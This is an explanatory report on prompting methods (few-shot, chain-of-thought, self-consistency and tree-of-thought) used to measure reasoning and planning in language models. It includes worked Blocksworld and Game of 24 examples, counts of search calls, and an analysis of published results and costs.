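# Tree-of-Thought, Chain-of-Thought and Few-Shot Prompting as Ways to Measure Planning and Reasoning in Language Models

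## What do the three prompting methods do, and what is elicitation?

Few-shot, chain-of-thought and tree-of-thought prompting are three ways to get an answer from a large language model. In few-shot prompting, the evaluator puts a few solved examples before the real question. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In tree-of-thought prompting, a separate program has the model suggest many possible steps and searches among them. An evaluator measuring how well a model reasons or plans must choose one of these methods or a similar one, and the score depends on the choice. Elicitation is the general name for what an evaluator does to get a model to perform a task after its training is finished.

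### Language models and prompts

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, based on the text so far. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If the program always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), the same question gets more or less the same answer every time. If it picks at random according to the probabilities (sampling), repeated runs give different answers, which several of the methods below rely on. Either way, it chooses only the next token. Sharon (2026) points out in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* that ordinary decoding has little ability to pause at a meaningful step, judge progress towards the goal, or back up.

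The prompt is the text the model receives before it starts to write. It includes the question and any instructions, examples or format requirements. Changing the prompt changes the probabilities of everything the model writes, but does not change the model itself.

### Direct, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting

The simplest method is direct prompting, which asks for only the answer. Some papers call it input-output (IO) prompting. The prompt may include solved examples.

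Few-shot prompting became standard practice with GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Until then, researchers usually adapted a model to a new task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues instead put examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). They typically used 10 to 100 examples, the number that fitted within GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens. Prompting with a single example is called one-shot, and prompting with an instruction but no examples is called zero-shot. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or only recognises one it met in training.

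Chain-of-thought prompting started as a change to the examples in a few-shot prompt. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, illustrate it with a problem about a man who has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. In an ordinary few-shot prompt, the solved example gives only the answer, 11. In their version, the example first works out that two cans of three make six balls, and that five plus six is 11. Both prompts end with a new question about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys six more. The model wrongly answers 27 after the ordinary prompt, but after the chain-of-thought prompt it works through the subtraction and addition in the style of the example and gets nine.

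A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) removed the examples in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, and the model wrote out its reasoning. They then gave that reasoning back to the model in a second prompt, with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", so that a program could extract the answer. They called this method zero-shot-CoT and renamed the earlier one few-shot-CoT.

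So examples and steps are separate choices, and an evaluator can combine them freely:

| | Answer alone | Steps, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| **No solved examples** | zero-shot direct prompting | zero-shot CoT ("Let's think step by step") |
| **Solved examples** | few-shot direct prompting | few-shot CoT |

Papers that compare "few-shot" with "chain-of-thought" are usually comparing examples that give only answers with examples that also show steps (the bottom row). This distinction helps explain the labels in model reports. Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), for instance, lists one knowledge test as "5-shot" and a harder version of it as "5-shot, CoT".

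Under direct prompting, a model asked for only the answer may still write out its reasoning. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) examines 20 published comparisons between chain-of-thought and a direct answer, and in 16 of them nothing prevented the model from doing this. The paper therefore distinguishes requested direct answers from forced ones. To force an answer, the evaluator starts the model's reply with the opening words of the answer and cuts it off after a few more tokens, which leaves no room for reasoning.

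### Why a score needs a method attached

In 2022 Kojima and colleagues ran all four cells of the table above on one OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The model got 10.4% right with zero-shot direct prompting, 15.6% with eight examples, 40.7% with the step-by-step sentence and 48.7% with eight examples that included steps. By September 2024 leading models did so well on GSM8K that it was no longer useful for distinguishing between them, as OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) noted. But text-davinci-002 has no single GSM8K score, because any model's score also depends on the elicitation method. This is the whole procedure that produced the answers: the prompt, the examples, the number of samples and any program wrapped around the model.

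Official bodies now use similar language. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), defines capability elicitation as unlocking or enhancing a trained model's abilities in order to measure them at a level that suits the purpose of the test. That level need not be the model's maximum, since an evaluator may want to know how the model does in ordinary use. The guide calls the full set of operational procedures, from selecting test items to scoring, the evaluation protocol. It also warns that a prompt poorly suited to a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one.

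Prompting is only one elicitation technique. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, also lists giving the model a command line or internet access, generating several candidate answers and choosing the best, and having several copies of a model criticise each other. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. With effects that large, model A could beat model B under one method and lose to it under another, which is called rank reversal.

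### Many chains, and trees

A chain of thought can go wrong at any step, and a simple remedy is to sample several and take a vote. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, gave the model a chain-of-thought prompt, sampled 40 outputs independently, discarded the reasoning and returned the most common final answer. The idea is that correct reasoning leads to the same answer even when the steps differ, while mistakes lead to a variety of answers. Self-consistency requires no extra training or second model, but it only works when a program can match the answers against each other, as with numbers or multiple-choice letters.

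Generating forty chains also produces roughly forty times as much output as generating one, so any comparison between methods has to account for the compute budget, meaning the tokens, model calls or money each method uses per problem.

In tree-of-thought, which Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Tree of Thoughts*, a model works in steps called "thoughts", each a piece of text such as one equation or one move. The model suggests several possible next steps (as the generator) and judges the resulting partial solutions (as the evaluator). An ordinary search program selects which partial solutions to extend and which to drop.

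### Reasoning models and thinking mode

When these methods were introduced, models reasoned at length only if the prompt led them to. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs) to use a chain of thought productively. According to OpenAI, o1 learned to correct its mistakes and to try another approach when the current one fails. A model that is trained this way and writes a long chain of thought before it answers is called a reasoning model.

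Some reasoning models let the user turn long reasoning on or off, and the "on" setting is called thinking mode. In Qwen3, a family of downloadable models from the Chinese company Alibaba, thinking mode makes the model write its reasoning inside a marked block before it responds. When the user turns thinking off, the software places an empty block at the start of the reply, and the model is trained to go straight to the answer, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes. Qwen3 also accepts a thinking budget, which caps how much it may reason. Other models have a "reasoning effort" setting with a similar purpose.

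This has changed what the old labels mean. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) uses "direct" to mean thinking off and "chain-of-thought" to mean thinking on. Both conditions use the same instructions and allow solved examples. They differ in the thinking switch, the sampling settings, whether the examples show any reasoning, and an extra turn that extracts the answer when thinking is on. A reader who took "chain-of-thought" in its 2022 sense would misunderstand the experiment. Ariel and colleagues report that the flagship models of three leading developers now reject any request to run with reasoning off, so this comparison can no longer be run on them.

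### Planning problems and Blocksworld

A planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal, and a set of actions with rules. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A solution is a sequence of actions, each legal at the moment it comes up, that ends in a state where the goal holds. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, turned this textbook definition into a test for language models, and one of their two starting domains was Blocksworld, an old favourite of planning research. It has some blocks, a table and one hand that can hold a single block. A block is clear if nothing sits on top of it and the hand is not holding it. There are four actions:

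| Action | Legal when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a block | the block is on the table and clear, and the hand is empty | the hand holds the block |
| Put down a block | the hand holds the block | the block is on the table, and the hand is empty |
| Stack a block on another | the hand holds the first block, and the second is clear | the first block sits on the second, which is no longer clear, and the hand is empty |
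| Unstack a block from another | the first block sits on the second and is clear, and the hand is empty | the hand holds the first block, and the second is clear |

Blocksworld is useful because a checker, a program that tests whether a solution is correct, can execute a proposed plan and determine whether it works. The checker accepts any plan that reaches the goal, unless the test also requires the shortest one. In a PlanBench example, GPT-4's plan counted as a success even though it used six actions when four would have been enough. Evaluators always need a checker or something like it for scoring, but a method has an advantage if it is also allowed to use one during its search for an answer.

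Take three blocks in a tower, with A on B, B on C, and C on the table. The goal is to have C on B. (The problem comes from Sharon, who uses a simpler set of moves.) As a few-shot prompt with answers alone, it might look like this, with the rules above it:

```
Start: B is on A. A and C are on the table. The hand is empty.
Goal: A is on C.
Plan: unstack B from A; put down B; pick up A; stack A on C.
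```

Start: C is on B. A and B are on the table. The hand is empty.
Goal: A is on C.
Plan: pick up A; stack A on C.

Start: A is on B. B is on C. C is on the table. The hand is empty.
Goal: C is on B.
Plan:
```

The model continues from the last word. A correct continuation is "unstack A from B; put down A; unstack B from C; put down B; pick up C; stack C on B".

With a chain-of-thought prompt, the answer would run more like this:

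> C has to move, but it is at the bottom of the tower, so A and B must come off first. A is clear and the hand is empty, so unstack A from B and put it down. Now B is clear, so unstack it from C and put it down. B and C are both clear and the hand is empty, so pick up C and stack it on B, which achieves the goal.

The full plan then follows, in the same format as before. Unlike the plan alone, the extra text tracks the state, in particular which blocks are clear after each action.

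A tree search does not begin by asking for a plan. Its first request to the model would be something like this:

```
Start: A is on B. B is on C. C is on the table. The hand is empty.
Goal: C is on B.
Plan so far: none.
Propose one legal next action.
```

Here the only legal action is to unstack A from B, so a good generator would propose just that. Later, once the hand holds B, the model could put it on the table, stack it on A, or return it to C. The first two both lead to a solution in six actions, and the third undoes the previous move. Self-consistency is an awkward fit for such cases because two correct chains can end in different plans, which a vote would count as competing answers.

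In Yao and colleagues' notation, x is the problem, y is the answer, and p(y|x) is the probability that the model produces y after reading x. Direct prompting samples the answer once, y ~ p(y|x), where "~" means "sampled from". Chain-of-thought prompting first samples steps z₁…zₙ, each based on the problem and the steps before it, and then samples the answer, y ~ p(y|x, z₁…zₙ). Self-consistency repeats this k times and returns the most common y. Ordinary chain-of-thought produces the steps and answer as one continuous text, so there is no need to define where each step ends. Tree search requires that definition because it works with partial solutions, each made up of x and the steps so far, z₁…zᵢ. In Blocksworld, the natural step is a single action.

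## How does a tree-of-thought search work, step by step?

In a tree-of-thought search, the search program stores the tree, and the model has no access to it. Each call to the model starts from a fresh prompt, so the program has to include any necessary information about the problem and the steps so far. Yao and colleagues call each partial solution a state. The root of the tree contains only the problem, and each branch adds one thought.

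### The four design choices

Applying the method to a new task requires deciding what counts as one thought. Yao and colleagues suggest making it small enough that the model can produce varied, promising candidates, but big enough that the model can evaluate whether a candidate helps. A single token is usually too small to evaluate, and a whole book is too big to generate well. They used one equation as a thought in an arithmetic puzzle and one word in a crossword. In a creative writing task, where the model had to write four paragraphs that each ended in a given sentence, a thought was a plan for the whole passage.

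The generator then produces up to k candidate thoughts from a state. It can send the same prompt k times and sample independently, which suits long thoughts such as writing plans, because two random plans are rarely the same. Short thoughts would often repeat, so the program instead uses a "propose" prompt to ask for a list of different next steps in a single reply. Sharon warns that such lists can still lack variety, because chat models tend to return to a few high-probability ideas.

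The evaluator judges how promising each state is. Chess programs traditionally used hand-written rules for this, and the Go program AlphaGo used a trained network. Tree-of-thought prompts the language model instead, in one of two ways. In the first, the model rates each state separately, with a number from 1 to 10 or a label such as "sure" or "impossible". In the second, the model sees several states side by side and picks the best, and the program repeats this and counts the votes. Voting suits tasks such as creative writing, where a plan is hard to score by itself but easier to compare with others. However, a vote only ranks the states shown together, so the program can't use it to compare them with states elsewhere in the tree.

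The remaining choice is the search algorithm. Yao and colleagues used two.

### Breadth-first and depth-first search

Their breadth-first search advances several states together, one thought at a time:

1. Start with a set that contains only the problem.
2. For each state in the set, have the model generate up to k next thoughts. Each thought, added to its state, makes a new candidate.
3. Have the model evaluate every candidate.
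4. Keep the b candidates with the highest values and drop the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the states contain T thoughts.
6. Take the state with the highest value and have the model write the final answer from it.

In textbooks, breadth-first search keeps every state at each level. Keeping only the best b states is usually called beam search, and Sharon classifies the algorithm that way. A beam search cannot backtrack, so if the evaluator gives a low value to the only state that leads to a solution, the program permanently drops that state.

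Depth-first search follows one path for as long as it looks promising:

1. Start at the problem.
2. If the current state contains T thoughts, have the model write an answer, record it and go to step 6.
3. Otherwise, have the model generate candidate thoughts, and sort them from most to least promising.
4. Evaluate the next untried candidate. If its value is no higher than a set threshold, discard it, along with everything that might have followed from it, and try the next one.
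5. If its value is above the threshold, make it the current state and go to step 2.
6. When a state has no untried candidates or has produced an answer, go back to its parent and continue from step 4.

Yao and colleagues used this version for crosswords with five words across and five down. At each state, the program turned the letters already in the grid into patterns for the remaining clues. It prompted the model five times for words to enter, with a confidence level for each, and combined the replies into one sorted list. The model then judged whether each remaining clue still had a possible answer. For example, if the clue was "To heap" and the pattern began with "tm", no word would fit, so the program abandoned that branch and went back. It stopped after 100 search steps and submitted the deepest state it had reached.

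Depth-first search can recover from a bad early word, which the beam search cannot do unless a better alternative is still in its set. But depth-first search can use its whole budget below one bad word if the evaluator doesn't detect the problem.

### A worked example: 4, 9, 10 and 13

In the Game of 24, the player must combine four numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24, using each number exactly once. A thought is one operation on two of the remaining numbers, so every solution has three thoughts. The original code, Princeton NLP's *Official Repo of Tree of Thoughts (ToT)*, runs this task with a propose prompt, three evaluations per state and b = 5.

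Hugging Face's *Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* (2025), a community tutorial, reproduces the prompts. The propose prompt has one solved example, which lists eight possible next steps for another set of numbers, and then ends like this:

```
Input: 4 9 10 13
Possible next steps:
```

Nothing in this prompt mentions 24. The model just continues the pattern, writing one operation per line and, in brackets, the numbers left afterwards.

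The program then sends the model the numbers left by each candidate, in a value prompt with eight solved examples. The model tries a few combinations and ends with the label "sure", "likely" or "impossible" (the paper uses "maybe" where the released prompt uses "likely"). The label is "sure" if the model finds a way to reach 24, and "impossible" if the numbers are clearly too big or too small. The program samples this judgment three times and adds up the results, counting 20 for each "sure", 1 for each "likely" and 0.001 for each "impossible".

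Here is how the first step might go. The proposals and labels are made up for illustration, but the scores follow the released weights:

| Proposed step | Numbers left | Three judgments | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | sure, sure, sure | 60 | yes |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | sure, sure, sure | 60 | yes |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | sure, sure, sure | 60 | yes |
| 9 + 10 = 19 | 4, 13, 19 | sure, likely, likely | 22 | yes |
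| 9 − 4 = 5 | 5, 10, 13 | likely, likely, likely | 3 | yes |
| 13 − 4 = 9 | 9, 9, 10 | likely, likely, impossible | 2.001 | no |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | impossible, impossible, impossible | 0.003 | no |
| 4 × 9 = 36 | 10, 13, 36 | impossible, impossible, impossible | 0.003 | no |

The state with 4, 13 and 19 can reach 24, because 19 − 13 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24. In this example the model finds that solution in only one of three attempts, but one "sure" label outweighs even three "likely" labels. The state with 5, 10 and 13 cannot reach 24, but the search keeps it because the model could not rule it out.

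The weights are a design choice too. Sharon gives 2, 1 and 0 as example weights for such labels. With those weights, a state judged "sure" once and "impossible" twice would score 2 and rank below a state judged "likely" three times, which would score 3. With the released weights, the first state would rank higher.

At the second step, the program sends a propose prompt for each of the five surviving states. From 4, 4 and 10, one proposal is 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, an easy pair for the evaluator to rate because their product is 24. The third step is 4 × 6 = 24. In the released code, the model must then combine these two lines with the first step, 13 − 9 = 4, into a single equation, (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24, and the program then prompts it to judge whether the equation is correct. The search therefore uses no checker other than the model itself, although a program scores the answer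 afterwards.

This puzzle illustrates the search well but would be a poor test, because the tutorial's copies of the prompts contain 4, 9, 10 and 13 as a solved example, and the value prompt even labels 4, 4 and 10 "sure". The search is also random, since the model samples both its proposals and its judgments. When the research group reran its full experiment, it scored 69% instead of the original 74%.

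### Counting the calls

Suppose the generator always returns eight proposals, and count each reply from the model as one call:

| Step | States extended | Proposal calls | Candidates | Evaluation calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 24 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 40 | 120 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 40 | 120 |
| **Total** | **11** | **11** | **88** | **264** |

That makes 275 calls. Writing a final equation for each of the five remaining states and judging each equation three times adds up to 20 more. A single chain of thought takes one call. Calls vary in length, so the ratio of calls is not the ratio of compute. Almost all of the calls in the tree search go to evaluation rather than proposing steps.

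In general, with n judgments per candidate and at least b proposals per state, the search makes

(1 + (T − 1)b) × (1 + nk)

calls before the final answer. The first bracket counts the states that the program extends. The second counts the calls for each of them: one proposal call, plus n judgments for each of the k candidates. With k = 8 and n = 3, the second bracket is always 25, and the total grows like this:

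| States kept per step | 3 thoughts deep | 6 thoughts deep | 10 thoughts deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 150 | 250 |
| 5 | 275 | 650 | 1,150 |
| all | 1,825 | 936,225 | about 3.8 billion |

Pruning to a fixed b makes each extra thought add the same number of calls instead of multiplying the total by about eight. The search therefore needs an evaluator to decide what to prune, and its results depend heavily on the quality of those judgments.

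Eight proposals per state is an assumption, because the propose prompt lets the model decide how many steps to list. In an example from Hugging Face, GPT-4 lists seven steps for one set of four numbers, six when three numbers are left and four when two are left. There are 36 possible first steps for four different numbers, because they make six pairs and each pair allows six operations (subtraction and division work in either order). There are then up to 18 second steps and six third steps, which makes up to 3,888 sequences in all. A conventional program could try them all almost instantly, so solving the Game of 24 doesn't require a language model, but the game is useful for testing how well a model guides a search.

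### Simpler methods as small trees

Yao and colleagues describe direct prompting, chain-of-thought and self-consistency as special cases of their framework, meaning trees with limited depth or breadth:

| Method | Shape of the tree | How the program chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | the problem, then one answer | no choice |
| Chain-of-thought | one path, with a single candidate at each step | no choice |
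| Self-consistency | many complete paths that separate at the root | the most common final answer |
| Tree-of-thought | branches at every step | the model's judgments of partial solutions |

Chain-of-thought is equivalent to tree-of-thought search with k and b both set to 1. With only one candidate, the evaluator has no effect. Self-consistency samples many chains, but it branches only once and runs each chain to the end before comparing them. It therefore cannot stop a chain that went wrong in its first line, or continue a good first line in several ways.

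This describes the trees accurately, but real experiments change more than their shape. In the Game of 24, a person decided that each thought should be one operation on two numbers, that there should be three thoughts, and that "too big" and "too small" were good reasons to give up on a state. Those decisions draw on knowledge of the puzzle. The chain-of-thought prompt includes some of the same knowledge, since its examples also work through three operations and list the numbers left, but it has no equivalent of the value prompt.

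The program also keeps track of the state. Hugging Face gives an example in which GPT-4 had to make 24 from 1, 1, 1 and 8 with a chain-of-thought prompt. It correctly wrote that 1 and 16 were left after two steps, but then added an 8 that it had already used. In a tree search, the next propose prompt would have contained only 1 and 16, so the model would not have seen the 8 there. However, the program copies the list of remaining numbers from the model's text without checking it. In the tutorial's tree search on the same puzzle, the model proposed 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 as a single step, and the program added it to the tree even though each step may combine only two numbers.

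Tree-of-thought also makes many more model calls than chain-of-thought. If it does better on a test, the reason could be the branching, the way a person divided the problem into thoughts, the bookkeeping or the larger number of attempts. A fairer test of branching would keep the same division into thoughts, the same prompts and the same program, set b and k to 1, and use the leftover calls for repeated runs.

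### Tree-of-thought as heuristic search

Computer scientists studied tree search long before language models existed, and Sharon describes tree-of-thought in their terms for heuristic search. Heuristic search algorithms use an estimate, called the heuristic, to decide where to look first.

| Classical term | Meaning | In the Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| State | where the search has got to | the four numbers and the operations so far |
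| Successor function | produces the next states | the propose prompt |
| Path cost, g | the cost of the steps so far | none |
| Heuristic, h | an estimate of what lies ahead | the "sure", "likely" and "impossible" labels |
| Pruning rule | which states to drop | keep the best five at each step |
| Goal test | whether a state is a solution | whether the equation is valid and equals 24 |

In classical search, h estimates the remaining cost to the goal. A* always extends the state with the lowest f = g + h, where g is the cost of reaching that state from the start. If h never overestimates the remaining cost, A* is guaranteed to find a lowest-cost solution.

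Sharon illustrates these values with the three-block tower from the previous section, where A is on B, B is on C, and the goal is to have C on B. Here, picking up a block and placing it counts as one action. Suppose the plan so far moves A to the table and B onto A. The model proposes three next actions: put A on C, put C on B, or put B on the table. A simulator rejects the first because B is on top of A. Each of the other two gives a plan with three actions, so g = 3 for both. The model estimates that no actions remain after putting C on B and about one remains after putting B on the table, so the f values are 3 and 4. The program chooses the plan with f = 3, and the simulator confirms that it reaches the goal.

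Most tree-of-thought systems estimate the chance of success rather than the remaining distance. Higher is better for these estimates, so they must be converted (for example, to −log h) before being added to a path cost. More importantly, a language model's estimate may overestimate the remaining cost, so the guarantee of A* no longer holds. None of the systems in Sharon's survey calculates its heuristic from an explicit model of the task, even where a program could easily check the finished solution.

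Classical search programs also detect duplicates, meaning different paths that arrive at the same situation. Tree-of-thought usually treats every sequence of thoughts as a separate state. In the worked example, 13 − 9 followed by 10 − 4 leaves 4 and 6, and so does 10 − 4 followed by 13 − 9. The states that began with 13 − 10 and 9 + 10 can also reach 4 and 6, so after the second step, four of the five places in the beam could hold the same pair. Duplicates also appear within a single list of proposals. Of the seven first steps that GPT-4 proposed for 1, 1, 1 and 8 in the tutorial, four left 1, 1 and 8. A program could easily merge duplicates in arithmetic, but Sharon considers reliable detection an open problem where states are free text, since two differently worded thoughts may describe the same situation.

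The survey also finds that the choice of search algorithm varies with the length of the solution. When solutions are short, as in the Game of 24, systems tend to compare several alternatives at every step. When solutions are longer, as in crosswords and programming, systems tend to follow one path until it ends or looks hopeless before comparing it with others. Sharon does not claim that this is the best arrangement, and the survey covers only about a dozen examples.

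### Other methods with the same name

The name "tree-of-thought" covers several quite different methods. *Large Language Model Guided Tree-of-Thought* (Long, 2023) proposed one independently in the same month as Yao and colleagues. Long's system has a prompter that requests the next step, a checker, a memory that stores earlier states, and a controller that determines when to backtrack. For Sudoku, the checker is a program that checks boards against the rules. The controller returns to the parent state if the checker rejects the current board, or if the search has already explored more than five continuations from that board.

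With OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and up to 100 rounds per puzzle, this system solved 27 of 30 small puzzles, with grids from three by three to five by five. This is a different kind of result from a Game of 24 score because Long's checker reliably detects when a board breaks a rule, while Yao and colleagues' program relies on the model's judgment. But the checker cannot determine whether a legal board can still be completed, and Long suspects this is why the search sometimes ran out of rounds.

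Other systems use Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm best known from programs that play Go. Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, call their version Reasoning via Planning, or RAP. It repeats four phases until it has used up its budget:

1. Selection: start at the root and follow the most promising branches to the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion: have the model suggest several actions there, and have it predict the state that each would produce.
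3. Simulation: continue from one of the new states, choosing the action with the best immediate reward each time, until the path ends.
4. Back-propagation: use the rewards along the path to update the value of every action on it.

In the selection phase, the program picks the action a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + w √(ln N(s) / N(c))

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated future reward of taking action a in state s, N(s) is how often the search has visited s, N(c) is how often it has visited the state that a leads to, and w sets how strongly it favours less explored branches. Suppose w = 1 and the search has visited s ten times. One action has Q = 0.6 and eight visits, which gives about 1.14. Another has Q = 0.5 and two visits, which gives about 1.57, so the program tries the second even though its estimated reward is lower. A beam search scores each state once, but RAP can return to an early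 choice and revise its value using later results.

RAP also requires the model to predict how each action changes the world. In Blocksworld, Hao and colleagues' program lists the currently legal actions, and part of the reward depends on how many of the goal's conditions the predicted state meets. The search therefore gets help with the rules and the goal, which an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt does not provide.

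At the other extreme, some people use the name for a single prompt. In *Using Tree-of-Thought Prompting to boost ChatGPT's reasoning* (2023), the developer dave1010 told the model to imagine three experts who each write one step, share it with the group and leave if they realise they are wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 then correctly answered one question, about where a ball had fallen out of a cup, that it had got wrong with a chain-of-thought prompt. The developer acknowledges that the three-expert prompt lacks parts of the full framework and has not been tested extensively.

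In this report's terms, the three-experts prompt is a form of chain-of-thought, because the model writes one continuous text in one call, each expert's words influence the next expert's, and no program evaluates or removes anything. In dave1010's example, two of the experts admit a mistake, but neither leaves.

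## How large is the gain on puzzles, and does it survive an equal budget?

The best-known evidence for tree-of-thought dates from May 2023, when Yao and colleagues tested it on GPT-4, the leading model at the time. GPT-4 solved 4% of a set of arithmetic puzzles with chain-of-thought and 74% with tree-of-thought. The search used far more computation than a single chain, which could explain the gain, so later researchers have tested simpler methods with a similar budget.

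### The Game of 24

The puzzles came from a website that ranks 1,362 Game of 24 problems by how long people take to solve them. Yao and colleagues used problems 901 to 1,000, which are relatively hard.

The direct prompt had five solved examples. The chain-of-thought prompt had the same kind of examples with three intermediate equations added to each. The researchers sampled each prompt 100 times per game and averaged the results. They reused the 100 chain-of-thought samples from each game for self-consistency. They also tried refinement, in which GPT-4 gave a direct answer and then had up to ten chances to reflect on its mistakes and correct the answer.

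| Method | Help from a checker? | Games solved |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting, one answer | no | 7.3% |
| Chain-of-thought, one answer | no | 4.0% |
| Self-consistency, 100 chains | no | 9.0% |
| Refinement, up to 10 rounds | yes | 27% |
| Best of 100 direct answers | yes | 33% |
| Best of 100 chains | yes | 49% |
| Tree-of-thought, b = 1 | no | 45% |
| Tree-of-thought, b = 5 | no | 74% |

"Best of 100" counts a game as solved if any of the 100 answers is correct, which assumes a checker that can pick out the right one. Refinement also needed a checker, because GPT-4 got another chance only if its equation was wrong. Tree-of-thought relied on GPT-4's own judgments, so the comparison between 74% and 49% is, if anything, unfair to tree-of-thought.

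Chain-of-thought did slightly worse here than asking for the answer alone. About 60% of the chains had already failed after the first step, such as "4 + 9", because the remaining numbers could no longer make 24. Nothing in the prompt encouraged GPT-4 to go back.

With b = 1, the search has no alternatives to fall back on, but GPT-4 still lists and rates several next steps before the program commits to one. This search gains 41 of the 70 percentage points between chain-of-thought and the full search, though the gain may not come entirely from listing and rating, because the division into steps and the program's bookkeeping changed too. Keeping five states instead of one added the other 29 points. By the formula in the previous section, searching with one state takes about a quarter as many calls as searching with five.

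### Crosswords, writing and school mathematics

The crosswords were harder. Yao and colleagues tested 20 puzzles and averaged ten samples per puzzle for the two simpler methods.

| Method | Letters correct | Words correct | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 38.7% | 14% | 0% |
| Chain-of-thought | 40.6% | 15.6% | 1% |
| Tree-of-thought | 78% | 60% | 20% |
| Same search, best state picked with the answer key | 82.4% | 67.5% | 35% |
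| Tree-of-thought without pruning | 65.4% | 41.5% | 5% |
| Tree-of-thought without backtracking | 54.6% | 20% | 5% |

Pruning helped on average, but it also threw away some correct solutions. Without pruning, the search reached the solution to four puzzles but submitted only one, because the rule for choosing a final state picked the wrong state for the other three. Three of the four were puzzles the normal search had failed to solve within its 100 steps. GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct words because they were rare. For example, it took "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda".

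The backtracking result is harder to interpret. Without backtracking, the program kept filling in the most promising clue and could overwrite earlier words, but it stopped after at most 20 steps. The drop from 60% to 20% correct words therefore reflects a smaller budget as well as the loss of backtracking.

In the creative writing task, GPT-4 itself scored the passages for coherence from 1 to 10. The averages were 6.19 for direct prompting, 6.93 for chain-of-thought and 7.56 for tree-of-thought. Some of the researchers also compared pairs of passages without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred tree-of-thought in 41 cases and chain-of-thought in 21, with 38 ties. But repeatedly asking GPT-4 to improve a direct answer raised its average score to 7.67, slightly above tree-of-thought, without any tree search.

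Ordinary reasoning questions left little room for improvement. Yao and colleagues took 100 questions from GSM8K and had GPT-4 write five strategies, vote for one, write five solutions based on it and vote again. This got 90% right, compared with 86% for a single chain of thought and 51% for direct prompting. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, the tree scored 83% and the chain 82%. Even the four-point difference on GSM8K could easily be chance. The tree also produced ten texts plus the votes for every question, and the experiment had no self-consistency baseline with a similar budget.

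### What 100 attempts ought to achieve

The case for tree search therefore looks strongest on the Game of 24, and the objection about computation also matters most there. A single chain of thought succeeds 4% of the time, and a checker given 100 chains per game would find a correct answer in 49% of games. If every game had the same 4% chance per chain, the checker would find one in about 98% of games, because the probability that all 100 chains fail would be 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 0.017.

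This happens because the chance of success per chain, which averages 4%, differs greatly between games. Even if every game had a 1% chance per chain, 100 chains would solve about 63% of them, so many games must have had a lower chance than that. Sampling more chains helps only slowly on those games. If the chance is one in a thousand, it takes about 700 chains to have a 50% chance of at least one success.

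The same calculation shows a larger gap for direct prompting. If every answer had a 7.3% chance of being right on every game, 100 answers per game would solve more than 99.9% of games, but they solved 33%. GPT-4's direct answers were right more often than its chains, but they solved fewer of the games. On the games that each method solved at least once, the average success rate was about 22% for direct answers and 8% for chains. Chain-of-thought is therefore the better method for an evaluator who can take 100 answers and check them, but not for one who takes a single answer.

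Tree-of-thought solved at least 25 games that GPT-4 failed to solve with 100 chain-of-thought attempts at each. It must have made success on those games much more likely, rather than just giving GPT-4 more tries at the same low odds.

### What the search cost

Yao and colleagues reported the following costs per game:

| Method | Tokens generated | Prompt tokens | Cost | Games solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
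| 100 direct answers | 1,800 | 1,000 | $0.13 | 33% |
| 100 chains | 6,700 | 2,200 | $0.47 | 49% |
| Tree-of-thought | 5,500 | 1,400 | $0.74 | 74% |

With GPT-4, the tree search generated slightly fewer tokens than 100 chains and solved about 50% more games. But it cost 57% more, and the prompt tokens in the table can't explain why. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) lists GPT-4's August 2023 prices as $0.03 per 1,000 prompt tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 generated tokens. At those prices the tree search should have cost $0.37. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (Sel, Al-Tawaha and colleagues, 2024) gives 13,900 prompt tokens for the same search, which would bring the cost to $0.75. The table's figure of 1,400 is probably a typo for about 14,000.

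If so, the tree search processed about 19,400 tokens per game in total, more than twice the 8,900 for 100 chains. Most of the tree search's tokens were prompt tokens, because every call repeats the instructions and examples.

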